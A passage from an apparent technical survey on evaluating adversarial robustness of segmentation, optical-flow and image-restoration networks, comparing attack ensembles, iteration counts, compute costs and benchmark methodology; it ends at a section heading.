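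Large differences appear after far fewer iterations. When the experiment was repeated with UNet, the version trained against CosPGD kept 47.07% after three iterations of CosPGD, and the one trained against SegPGD kept 31.53%. After 100 iterations, the figures were 30.55% and 7.28%. A three-iteration test would have ranked the two correctly but greatly overstated the robustness of both.

### The standard answer in image classification

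Researchers who test image classifiers had the same problem and largely settled on a fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Its settings are the same for every network and dataset, so nobody has to tune a step size and nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. The standard version runs the following on each image:

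| Attack | Runs | Length of each run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations | 100 iterations |
| APGD with the DLR loss, targeted | 9 | 100 iterations | 900 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 iterations | 900 iterations |
| Square Attack, black-box | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss compares the network's score for the true class with its score for another class, then divides by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large scores don't make its gradient round to zero, as they can with cross-entropy. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and succeeds if that perturbation is within ε. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. Because it uses no gradients,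 it can succeed on networks where misleading gradients cause the other attacks to fail.

The total is 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries per image. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward one, that is at least 8,800 passes, compared with 40 for PGD with 20 iterations. Few images need all of these passes, because the standard code drops an image as soon as one attack has made the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein say the total computation is about the average of what earlier papers had used to evaluate their own defences.

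An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein give two reasons why this variety helps. Any one attack can fail badly on a classifier where at least one of the others still works well. And two attacks that leave the same accuracy may succeed on different images, so the combination lowers accuracy more than either alone.

AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since another attack may lower the accuracy further. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack had reached.

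### An ensemble for segmentation

AutoAttack doesn't carry over directly to dense prediction. Its nine target classes cover every wrong answer on CIFAR-10, but a segmentation network can give each pixel a different wrong answer, so no short list of targets covers every wrong output. An image also has to stay in the test after one success, because an attack that has flipped the predictions for half the pixels may still flip more.

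Croce and colleagues designed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) to fill this role. An early version ran APGD for 300 iterations with each of four losses, or 1,200 iterations per image. Three are masked cross-entropy, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the balanced cross-entropy from SegPGD. The fourth, a masked spherical loss, scales the class scores at each pixel to a vector of length 1 and then lowers the score of the true class.

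Each run also starts with a limit larger than ε and tightens it in stages, which lets the search move more freely at first. The later version of SEA uses three attacks. Two target pixel accuracy, one with the Jensen–Shannon loss and one with the masked loss, and they work best at different sizes of ε. The third targets mIoU with a balanced version of the masked loss.

Agnihotri and colleagues' timings imply 3.63 minutes per iteration for UNet on PASCAL VOC. At that rate, 20 iterations would take about 73 minutes and 1,200 would take about 73 hours.

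SEA has no black-box attack comparable to Square Attack. Croce and colleagues regard developing one for segmentation as a separate research problem and leave it to future work. They argue that gradient masking is typically not an issue for adversarially trained networks. SEA is therefore best suited to those networks, and a good score for another kind of defence would be weaker evidence of robustness.

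### Taking the worst result for each image

Combining several attacks requires a rule for choosing among their results. Suppose two attacks leave the following pixel accuracies on three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Attack B | 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Worst for each image | 10% | 20% | 50% | 27% |

Each attack alone gives an estimate of 40% robust accuracy. Taking the worst result for each image lowers the estimate to 27%, which is a valid upper bound because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

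The choice is less simple for mIoU, because researchers average it in two ways. The usual class-wise mIoU adds up each class's intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing. Image-wise mIoU computes the overlap in each image and then averages over images. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. After an attack, the network labels 8,000 pixels of the large bird correctly and none of the small one. If it labels nothing else as a bird, the class-wise score for birds is 8,000/10,100, or 79%. The image-wise score is the average of 80% and 0%, or 40%.

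Selecting the attack that gives the lowest mIoU for each image minimises the image-wise average, but not necessarily the class-wise mIoU, which depends on how errors add up across images. In one test with ten attacks on an adversarially trained DeepLabV3, this selection gave a class-wise mIoU of 6.20%, slightly higher than the 6.15% from one of the attacks alone.

### Ten attacks on published defences

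That test comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, by Levente Halmosi, Bálint Mohos and Márk Jelasity, the most thorough re-evaluation of robust segmentation networks so far. Several defended networks were supposedly robust yet performed almost as well as ordinary ones on clean images. Classifiers usually lose clean accuracy when they gain robustness, so Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the defences had faced only weak tests.

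They ran ten attacks on each of 22 adversarially trained networks and six ordinary ones, with ε = 8/255:

- the four attacks from the early version of SEA, with 300 iterations each;
- two attacks of their own, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, with 200 iterations each. Both replace PGD's fixed signed step with the optimiser Adam. PAdam-CE maximises cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos minimises the cosine similarity between the class scores and the true answer;
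- four attacks that look for the smallest sufficient perturbation. These are ALMAProx, PDPGD and two versions of DAG with different step sizes and up to 200 iterations. If the result exceeded ε, the researchers shrank it to fit.

Without ALMAProx and PDPGD, this already comes to as many as 2,000 iterations per image. Halmosi and colleagues chose the worst result separately for accuracy and for mIoU, so the figures for the same image can come from two different perturbations. The table gives a selection of their results on PASCAL VOC 2012, in percent, before and after the attack:

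| Network and training | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | 91.85 → 0.00 | 68.87 → 0.00 | 70.70 → 0.00 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 91.42 → 0.00 | 67.53 → 0.00 | 69.32 → 0.00 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, half of each batch attacked | 88.19 → 0.19 | 51.59 → 0.02 | 55.76 → 0.05 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, whole batch attacked | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |
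| UPerNet (tiny), from Croce and colleagues | 92.75 → 71.84 | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |

Every network trained on half clean and half attacked images fell to almost zero by all three measures. One of them, DDC-AT's PSPNet, had kept 74% mIoU after two iterations of BIM and 23% after ten of CosPGD, but here it keeps nothing. In Agnihotri and colleagues' ten-iteration test, DDC-AT had also scored six points higher than standard adversarial training, which Halmosi and colleagues appear to cover as "PGD-AT". Under the ten attacks, the PGD-AT PSPNet keeps 0.06%, so DDC-AT no longer has a lead.

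The evidence is strongest for DDC-AT and PGD-AT, because Halmosi and colleagues attacked the published weights. Gu and colleagues had not released the weights of their SegPGD-trained networks, so Halmosi and colleagues trained replacements with the published code. They conclude that the published networks show no sign of robustness, which for SegPGD training is a plausible inference from their own reproductions.

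Training only on attacked images gives some real robustness but greatly lowers clean mIoU. The UPerNet from Croce and colleagues avoids most of that loss. Under attack, its class-wise mIoU is a third, but its image-wise mIoU is only 13%. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this gap to the network protecting large objects but not small ones. Pixel accuracy obscures the weakness even more, because 74% of validation pixels are background. Excluding them lowers the network's accuracy under attack from 71.84% to 52.99%.

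### Longer attacks or more varied ones

The study raised the number of iterations and the number of attacks at the same time, so its headline figures can't show which made the difference. Its separate results for each attack help. These are for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and give the remaining image-wise mIoU in percent:

| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD, whole batch attacked | SegPGD, whole batch attacked |
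|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen–Shannon | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| ALMAProx | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| DAG, small step | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

For DDC-AT, one long run of PAdam-CE is enough to expose the lack of robustness, and adding nine more attacks makes only about a point of difference. The number of iterations therefore probably explains most of the collapse. But many iterations are not always enough. DAG with the small step was allowed 200 iterations and still left the network at 45.29%, so relying on it alone would have made DDC-AT seem successful.

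Using a variety of attacks matters more for the two networks that have some robustness. The strongest single attack is the Jensen–Shannon attack on the PGD-trained network and PAdam-CE on the SegPGD-trained one. In both cases, the full set of attacks lowers the score about 1.3 points further. Choosing the wrong single attack can make a bigger difference, since PAdam-Cos leaves the PGD-trained network's score more than five points higher than the Jensen–Shannon attack does.

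The weak attacks also produce the wrong ranking. The SegPGD-trained network is six points ahead under the full set of attacks, but the PGD-trained network is slightly ahead under ALMAProx and DAG, as it is on clean images.

### Whether 20 iterations are enough to compare networks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench*, by Agnihotri, Keuper and colleagues, is less demanding and treats 20 iterations as enough to judge the relative performance of networks. This saves considerable compute across the benchmark's thousands of evaluations. The claim is narrower than the one Halmosi and colleagues dispute, because it allows every score to be too high, as long as the errors are similar enough to keep the networks in the same order.

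Agnihotri and colleagues had also defended short runs when they presented CosPGD. They called 40 or more iterations very high for white-box attacks and cited AutoAttack as an example. AutoAttack uses 100 iterations in every gradient-based run, so 20 is low by the standard of image classification.

Work from 2026 shows that practice remains divided. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) compares its own attack, EroSeg, with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and another variant called RP-PGD over 3 to 50 iterations. EroSeg brings mIoU below 3% by the tenth. *TsallisPGD* runs every attack for 300 iterations. The four studies with measurements cover different ground:

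| Study | Networks | Longest run | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Mostly ordinary, some adversarially trained | 100 iterations, or 300 on UPerNet | Which attack is stronger |
| *Erosion Attack* | PSPNet and DeepLabV3 | 50 iterations | Which attack is stronger |
| *TsallisPGD* | Ordinary and adversarially trained | 300 iterations | Which attack is stronger |
| Halmosi and colleagues | 22 adversarially trained, 6 ordinary | 300 iterations for the longest SEA runs, ten attacks | How robust the networks really are |

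None of them ranks a large set of networks after 20 iterations and again under a strong ensemble of attacks. Testing the claim requires that comparison, and the literature of 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to contain one. The existing figures can still narrow down where 20 iterations are enough for a trustworthy result.

For ordinary segmentation networks under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 20 iterations of CosPGD are clearly enough to show that they aren't robust. DeepLabV3 is at 0.12% by then, so another 80 iterations can hardly change the conclusion. In the PSPNet and DeepLabV3 example, the ranking is stable from the tenth iteration, which supports the claim about relative performance. But the networks being ranked have all failed, so a lead of a tenth of a percentage point has no practical value.

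Under an ℓ2 limit, DeepLabV3's mIoU falls more slowly, and the attacks are further from their full effect after 20 iterations. Between iterations 20 and 100, CosPGD lowers mIoU by another 3.4 points and SegPGD by another 4.4. Two ordinary networks a couple of points apart after 20 iterations could easily swap ranks with more iterations.

For adversarially trained networks, the number of iterations needed depends on whether ε is larger than in training. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests on the UPerNet from Croce and colleagues, ten iterations of CosPGD at ε = 4/255, the size used in training, leave 64.17% mIoU. The full SEA, with 1,200 iterations, leaves 63.67% in their reproduction, so 120 times as many iterations lower mIoU by half a percentage point. At ε = 16/255, 20 iterations of CosPGD leave 6.54% mIoU and 300 leave 2.90%. Pixel accuracy falls from 24.93% to 8.78% between those two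 runs, so the shorter one overstates it almost threefold.

At ε = 8/255, the UPerNet scores 41.94% after 20 iterations of CosPGD and 38.69% after 300 iterations of SegPGD. What seems to be the same network, or a very similar one, scored 32.79% under Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks. They also prepared the images differently, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, as an absolute measure of this network's robustness, a 20-iteration result could be too high by several points or more.

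Comparing ordinary networks with defended ones is particularly risky because the two groups' gaps differ the most. The risk is small when the defended network is truly robust, since its lead is then large, but it is serious for defences like DDC-AT, which slow an attack down without stopping it. After ten iterations, such defences look clearly better than an ordinary network in the table, although a long enough attack reduces both to zero. Nobody seems to have published how much of that false lead would remain after 20 iterations.

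Optical flow and restoration have no equivalent of SEA, so their short runs are harder to check. On KITTI, CosPGD keeps moving RAFT's prediction closer to the target between 20 and 40 iterations. The deblurring tests stop at 20. In those tests, the adversarially trained NAFNet leads the adversarially trained Baseline network under CosPGD by 1.86 dB at five iterations, 0.93 dB at ten and 0.05 dB at 20. If that trend continued, a slightly longer run would reverse the order.

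## Why a comparison across tasks grows so large

Doubling the iterations roughly doubles the time for one attack run, and a comparison across tasks needs a great many runs. Within a single task, the count is a product:

runs = attacks × norms × values of ε × iteration counts × targets × seeds × trained models × datasets

A seed fixes the random starting points, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

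The size of a comparison is the product of several factors, so it can be large even when each factor is small. Agnihotri and colleagues compared CosPGD with PCFA on optical flow using one norm and 20 steps throughout. They still needed 144 runs to cover two attacks, four networks, two targets, three seeds and three sets of frames (KITTI and the two renderings of Sintel). Their test of SegFormer on ADE20K covered one network and one norm, but three attacks, six values of ε and six iteration counts produced 108 results.

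Testing several iteration counts doesn't always multiply the work. A researcher running PGD for 100 iterations can save the images after the third and score those too, instead of running a separate three-iteration attack. This doesn't work for SegPGD, because its pixel weights depend on the planned length of the run. At the third iteration, the weighting parameter λ is 0.33 in a three-iteration run and 0.01 in a 100-iteration run.

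Each vision task needs its own networks and datasets, because an optical flow network, for example, can't segment an image. Each new task therefore adds its own set of runs to the total instead of multiplying it.

### An illustration with ten flow networks

Suppose a team wants to test three attacks on ten optical flow networks, under two norms with three values of ε each. This requires 3 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 180 runs. Running 20 iterations of PGD with RAFT on Sintel took a measured 297.4 minutes. If every run took that long, the comparison would take about 892 GPU-hours, or 37 days on one GPU.

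The illustration assumes that all ten networks are as slow as RAFT, that every attack takes as long as PGD under either norm, and that the team uses V100 GPUs. It includes one target, one seed and one iteration count, and it treats both renderings of Sintel as one dataset. The table shows what happens when some of these choices change:

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Days on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
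| As above | 180 | 892 | 37 |
| KITTI instead of Sintel | 180 | 63 | 2.6 |
| Two targets and an untargeted version | 540 | 2,677 | 112 |
| The same with three seeds | 1,620 | 8,030 | 335 |
| PCFA as one of the three attacks, under ℓ2 only | 150 | about 1,930 | about 80 |

The last design has fewer runs but takes more than twice as long as the original. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues, each PCFA step takes ten backward passes, so 20 steps need about 200 gradient evaluations. At RAFT's measured speed on Sintel, one 20-step run would take about 44 hours.

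The original 180 runs are independent, so a well-equipped laboratory with eight GPUs could finish them in less than five days. Computing time becomes a serious obstacle when the team adds seeds and targets, or starts again with another task. The same 180-run design for segmentation would take about 267 hours at the speed measured for SegPGD on UNet, though on a different type of GPU. The CosPGD timings include no figure for estimating how long restoration would take.

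Published benchmarks can be much larger than this example. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 trained models on three datasets with nine attacks. For optical flow alone, a full grid would have 1,539 combinations before varying ε or the number of iterations.

Adding datasets is also harder than the formula suggests. *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (2025) points out that researchers usually fine-tune a flow network separately for each dataset, which makes its results hard to compare across datasets. With RAFT, for instance, Agnihotri and colleagues attacked versions fine-tuned for the dataset under test, while Schmalfuss and colleagues used weights without fine-tuning on KITTI. Performance is also correlated across datasets, so a second dataset may double the work but add less information than the first.

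Even benchmarks without attacks have to limit the number of combinations. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tests flow, stereo and scene flow (motion in three dimensions) on images with 20 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and rain. It uses only one severity level for each corruption because a single scene flow model already produced 2.1 terabytes of raw output. The same corrupted images can be used for every network, whereas a white-box attack has to compute new perturbations for each network because they depend on its weights.

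### Why results from one task don't carry over

A team could avoid most of this work if results on segmentation predicted results on flow and restoration. One obstacle is that error is measured differently in segmentation than in the other two tasks. A segmentation network assigns each pixel a class, which is either right or wrong. Flow and restoration networks predict continuous values that are almost never exactly right, so their error is measured by its size.

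SegPGD sorts pixels into correct and incorrect, so outside segmentation it needs an improvised rule, such as the equality check in the deblurring tests. On optical flow, Agnihotri and colleagues report similar results for SegPGD and plain PGD. After 20 iterations on KITTI, RAFT's prediction is 7.76 pixels from the target under SegPGD and 8.1 under PGD. The same equality check would explain the similarity, since it gives nearly every pixel the same weight. A tolerance, such as treating errors below 3 pixels as correct, would separate the pixels better but add another setting to test.

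Very different kinds of damage can also produce the same average error. If a flow network's prediction is off by 100 pixels at 1% of positions and perfect everywhere else, the average EPE is 1 pixel, the same as if every position were off by 1 pixel. Untargeted PGD and CosPGD attacks on RAFT reach similar averages in this way, but PGD's damage is more concentrated.

For this reason, KITTI also reports the share of outliers, meaning pixels whose error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. In the example, the first prediction has 1% outliers and the second has none. The formula printed in the CosPGD paper joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", which would count many small errors as outliers.

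PSNR treats large errors differently again, because it squares them. The mean squared error is 0.0025 whether 1% of a restored image's values are off by half the brightness range or every value is off by 5% of the range, so the PSNR is 26 dB in both cases. But the average absolute error is ten times as large in the second case. The same pattern of concentrated errors can therefore make an attack look strong by one score and weak by another.

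The scales differ too. mIoU can't fall below zero, and EPE has no upper limit. PSNR is logarithmic, so a loss of 10 dB means ten times the mean squared error.

### Different limits and different goals

Researchers also set up attacks differently in each task. Segmentation attacks are mostly untargeted and use an ℓ∞ limit, while optical flow attacks often have a target and use ℓ2. Schmalfuss and colleagues give part of the reason. In classification, an attack is strong if it needs only a small perturbation to produce a wrong class. Optical flow has no such threshold for success, so they fix the perturbation size and measure how close the prediction comes to the target.

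One exception to these habits is *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021), which uses ℓ∞ limits and includes both targeted and untargeted attacks. However, its four values of ε range from 0.002 to 0.02, all below the 8/255 (about 0.031) common in segmentation.

Attacks that use the same norm can also allow very different amounts of change. Agnihotri and colleagues allowed a perturbation of length 128/255, or about 0.5, in their ℓ2 tests on segmentation. Spread evenly over a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, this perturbation changes each value by about 0.06% of the brightness range. PCFA's limit of 0.005 per value allows 0.5%, almost nine times as much.

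Schmalfuss and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared PCFA with a patch attack, which places a coloured disc in both video frames. They estimated the disc's equivalent ℓ2 size at 0.40% to 3.97% per value, depending on how much its colours differed from the scene. This tenfold range shows how rough such a conversion can be, and they write that methods with different underlying concepts are difficult to compare.

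Whether an attack has a target also affects which result counts as strong. Schmalfuss and colleagues tried to reverse RAFT's predicted motion on KITTI, using two different losses and clipping to keep pixel values valid:

| Loss | Distance from the reversed motion | Distance from the original prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average end-point error | 22.48 pixels | 44.11 pixels |
| Cosine similarity | 129.44 pixels | 81.35 pixels |

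Measured by distance from the original prediction, the cosine loss is almost twice as destructive. But the attack's target was the reversed motion, which was only about 65 pixels from the original prediction, and the attack with the cosine loss ended about twice as far from that target as it started. The cosine loss would therefore rank first in an untargeted comparison and last in a targeted one.

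Confusing the two distances can also distort a comparison between papers. This may explain the surprisingly weak PCFA results in the CosPGD paper, where the column headings are probably swapped. The paper lists RAFT's prediction on KITTI as 29.17 pixels from the zero-motion target and 3.63 from the original prediction, while Schmalfuss and colleagues report nearly the reverse, 3.54 and 29.31. The results for the reversed-motion target show the same swap, and those for the other networks fit the pattern. If the headings are swapped, CosPGD and PCFA both came close to the target, and their tie is much better evidence of equal strength than the printed headings suggest.

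### Missing ground truth

An untargeted attack normally requires the correct answer for each image, called the ground truth. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that many benchmark datasets, including KITTI, Sintel and PASCAL VOC, don't publish it for their test images. They therefore attacked networks on validation images, which they note may differ slightly from test images. The deblurring dataset GoPro does provide the ground truth, with a sharp version of each of its 1,111 test photographs.

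White-box attacks need the gradient of the loss at every iteration. Websites that score uploaded predictions don't provide it, because they return only a final score.

A targeted attack doesn't need ground truth. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked flow networks on KITTI's test frames with zero motion as the target, then measured how far each prediction had moved from the network's original one. An untargeted attack could also use the original prediction in place of the true answer, but it would need a random start, because the error is zero before the first perturbation and gives no useful direction. In segmentation, this substitute would also treat the network's original mistakes as correct, so fixing them would look like damage.

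Schmalfuss and colleagues prefer the original prediction even where ground truth exists. They argue that accuracy and robustness are separate qualities that probably hinder each other, and that nobody knows the correct flow for a frame pair after an attack has changed it. The second argument seems weaker for changes too faint to see, since the objects in the scene still move the same way. But their results support treating accuracy and robustness separately. RAFT and GMA were highly accurate but not very robust, while SpyNet was the most robust of the five networks and the least accurate.

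Oei and colleagues use the same approach for image corruptions. Their main example shows its weakness, which is that a network that always gives the same output is perfectly stable but useless. They therefore report stability and accuracy as separate scores on the Spring benchmark.

Anyone comparing attacks across tasks has to choose between these approaches. If they measure segmentation against ground truth and flow against the original prediction, the segmentation score mixes clean accuracy with robustness, but the flow score doesn't.

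### What the CosPGD experiments covered

Agnihotri and colleagues present CosPGD as an attack for any pixel-wise task, under both norms, with or without a target. Their experiments cover about half of the possible combinations:

| Task | ℓ∞, untargeted | ℓ2, untargeted | ℓ∞, targeted | ℓ2, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | DeepLabV3, PSPNet, UNet and adversarially trained PSPNet and UPerNet on PASCAL VOC; UNet on Cityscapes; SegFormer on ADE20K | DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC; UNet on Cityscapes | – | – |
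| Optical flow | RAFT on KITTI | – | RAFT on KITTI and Sintel | RAFT, GMA, PWCNet and SpyNet on KITTI and Sintel |
| Restoration | Restormer, Baseline and NAFNet on GoPro (deblurring); Baseline and NAFNet on a smartphone dataset (denoising) | – | – | – |

Six of the twelve cells are empty. Restoration has results in only one. These experiments don't show whether CosPGD would help in a targeted attack on segmentation or an ℓ2 attack on deblurring. The paper's abstract also mentions disparity estimation, which measures depth using two cameras, but its overview of experiments lists none for that task.

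Untargeted ℓ∞ attacks are the only ones the paper tests on all three tasks. For optical flow, it tests them on one network and one dataset, where PGD and CosPGD perform almost equally. CosPGD looks strong on flow only in targeted attacks, which the paper did not run on the other two tasks.

The tests in the filled cells also differ. Most segmentation attacks run for up to 100 iterations, the ℓ∞ attacks on flow for up to 40, and the attacks on deblurring for up to 20. The comparison with PCFA uses three seeds, while the tables for the other experiments give a single value per setting. The ℓ2 limits differ too, because the flow tests use PCFA's settings.

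These gaps are understandable given the number of runs involved and the paper's purpose, which was to introduce an attack. But they limit its claim to generality, because the experiments show only that CosPGD can run on all three tasks, not that it has an advantage on all three under comparable conditions.

### Combining results from several tasks

Researchers may still want a single overall result from a benchmark. They can rank attacks or training methods that apply to all the tasks, but not networks, since few networks perform more than one task.

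One simple way is to count the tasks that each attack wins. Another is to express the damage relative to the clean score, which also takes account of its size. The following results for CosPGD and PGD, all after five iterations under an ℓ∞ limit, show that these methods can disagree:

| Task and network | Without attack | PGD | CosPGD | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DeepLabV3 (mIoU) | 76.17% | 8.00% | 1.84% | CosPGD |
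| Flow, RAFT on KITTI (distance from original prediction) | 0 | 17.8 pixels | 17.7 pixels | PGD |
| Deblurring, adversarially trained NAFNet (PSNR) | 29.91 dB | 15.76 dB | 17.33 dB | PGD |

PGD is the stronger attack on two of the three tasks, but CosPGD has the higher average when damage is measured as the share of the clean score lost. PGD removes 89.5% on segmentation and 47.3% on deblurring, an average of 68.4%. CosPGD removes 97.6% and 42.1%, an average of 69.8%. Flow can't be included in this average because its clean value is zero.

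The order changes again if the comparison uses errors instead of scores. PGD increases the gap to a perfect mIoU by a factor of 3.9 and the mean squared error in deblurring by a factor of about 26. For CosPGD, the factors are 4.1 and about 18, so PGD has the larger average effect, whether the mean is arithmetic or geometric. Comparing scores and comparing errors both measure damage relative to the clean result, and neither is obviously the right choice.

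Counting wins is no more reliable here. The flow attack was targeted, and CosPGD is slightly stronger when scored by distance from the target, with 14.3 pixels against 14.4. That score would give CosPGD two wins out of three, although a difference of 0.1 pixels could easily be due to chance. The count also depends on the choice of networks, since CosPGD would win deblurring too with the ordinary NAFNet instead of the adversarially trained one.

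Another problem with average ranks is that they depend on which other attacks are in the comparison. Suppose attack A narrowly beats attack B on two tasks and B clearly beats A on the third. With only these two, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two attacks are added that are weaker than both on the first two tasks but fall between them on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither attack's results have changed.

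Whichever method a benchmark uses, it should first average the results within each task. Otherwise a task with ten networks counts ten times as much as a task with one, and CosPGD's overall result would depend mostly on segmentation. It also helps to publish the separate results, as Oei and colleagues do for each type of corruption. They note that rain is a disturbance in self-driving but may be part of the scene in film editing, so the two applications need different summaries of the same tests.

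## What the large benchmarks tested and left out

No published benchmark seems to cover white-box attacks on segmentation, optical flow and restoration together. The large ones each cover one task or two related ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers semantic segmentation and object detection, in which a network draws a labelled box around each object. *FlowBench* covers optical flow. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) covers stereo disparity, the sideways shift of each point between a stereo camera's left and right images.

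| Benchmark | Task | Networks | Datasets | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemSegBench | Segmentation | 76 trained models | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| DetecBench | Object detection | 61 trained models | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| FlowBench | Optical flow | 57 trained models | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| DispBench | Stereo disparity | 4 architectures | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Shashank Agnihotri and Margret Keuper, two of the three researchers behind CosPGD, worked on all of these benchmarks. SemSegBench, DetecBench and DispBench also share their main attack settings, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. Agreement between these benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

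### What 6,139 evaluations contain

SemSegBench counts some network designs several times among its 76 models. The published list contains 29 combinations of an architecture with a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Most of these combinations have separate weights for two or three datasets, for a total of 71 trained models. Some Cityscapes networks appear twice in the results, at two crop sizes, which may account for the other five.

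The attacks cover only three of the four datasets: ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC 2012. The fourth appears to be ACDC, which contains street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The researchers used it to check whether artificial corruptions predict how networks perform in real bad weather. Nearly all the object detection results are for MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, because the researchers found only two detectors with weights for PASCAL VOC.

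SemSegBench contributes 2,052 evaluations and DetecBench 4,087. The paper doesn't report how many of these are attacks, but the totals equal exactly 27 evaluations per segmentation model and 67 per detector. If every segmentation model went through 15 corruptions and one clean test, at most 11 of its 27 evaluations can be attacks, or 836 in total. The main attack tests make up six of those 11, with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD each run under an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 limit.

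The 67 evaluations of each detector may be one clean test, 25 corruptions, one FGSM attack, and 20 scores each for BIM and PGD, one per iteration. This breakdown is a guess, but it adds up exactly, and the paper plots BIM and PGD scores over 0 to 20 iterations. If it is right, 40 of the 67 evaluations could come from two attack runs, with the score recorded after every iteration.

The totals divide evenly, which is odd because the researchers didn't run every test on every network. For example, they couldn't run SegPGD or CosPGD on the segmentation network Mask2Former, which accounts for 15 of the listed models. The totals may therefore count every planned evaluation, including some that nobody completed.

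The number of evaluations is a poor measure of computation. A corruption test takes one forward pass per image, while a 20-iteration attack takes 41 passes: 20 forward, 20 backward and a final forward pass for the score. Six attacks therefore take 246 passes per image, about 94% of the total for all 22 evaluations. The clean test and 15 corruption tests together take the other 16.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* does not report GPU-hours, but the CosPGD timings allow a rough estimate for segmentation. In those timings, a 20-iteration SegPGD run on UNet took 89 minutes. The benchmark ran six attacks on most segmentation models and two on each Mask2Former model, or about 400 runs. If each took 89 minutes, the total would be about 590 GPU-hours, or 25 days on one GPU. The actual total is probably higher, since many of the networks are much larger than UNet.

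Most experiments ran on a single GPU, which the paper lists as a V100 with 40 GB of memory. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 GB and the newer A100 with 40 GB, so either the GPU name or the memory size must be wrong. SegFormer and Mask2Former with large backbones needed an A100 with 80 GB or an H100.

The researchers say that testing every architecture, setting and attack configuration was infeasible, so they chose the most prominent networks. They also limited the attacks in their main comparison to 20 iterations, which they consider enough for comparing networks.

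### A worst-case score for each network

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* summarises each network's results under attack in one number, the Reliability Measure (ReM). For segmentation it is

ReM = min(mIoU under PGD, mIoU under SegPGD, mIoU under CosPGD)

with the norm, ε and number of iterations held fixed. For detectors, it is the lower score under BIM and PGD, measured in mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

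This minimum is weaker than the worst-case score that Croce et al. and Halmosi et al. use, because it compares averages over the whole dataset instead of choosing the worst attack for each image. In the earlier three-image example, a score built like ReM would be 40% instead of 27%.

The two detection attacks, BIM and PGD, differ only in their starting point, so taking the lower of their scores is much like running one of them with an extra restart. The researchers chose them because they work on every architecture without changes, and they concede that attacks designed for detectors could expose weaknesses that these two miss.

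The comparison can be uneven even within one benchmark, as Mask2Former shows. Most segmentation networks output class scores for each pixel, but Mask2Former predicts a set of masks with a class for each mask. SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former's standard code does not provide. Its ReM therefore depends on PGD alone, while the ReM of other networks is the lowest of their scores under the three attacks.

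Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than other networks after 20 iterations of PGD at ε = 8/255. The researchers checked this on ADE20K with 40 iterations and a much smaller perturbation limit, ε = 2/255. Mask2Former fell to 0.35% mIoU, while a small SegFormer kept 3.8%. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the same Mask2Former model's true worst-case score at 8/255 can't be above 0.35%. If an attack at 8/255 gives a higher score, it missed a more damaging perturbation.

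The paper therefore concludes in an appendix that Mask2Former is only harder to attack, rather than more robust. But its main text calls Mask2Former more robust than the larger InternImage networks, and uses this as evidence that architecture matters more than size. The appendix's conclusion greatly weakens that example, at least under the ℓ∞ limit.

### Why attacks at ε = 8/255 could not separate the networks

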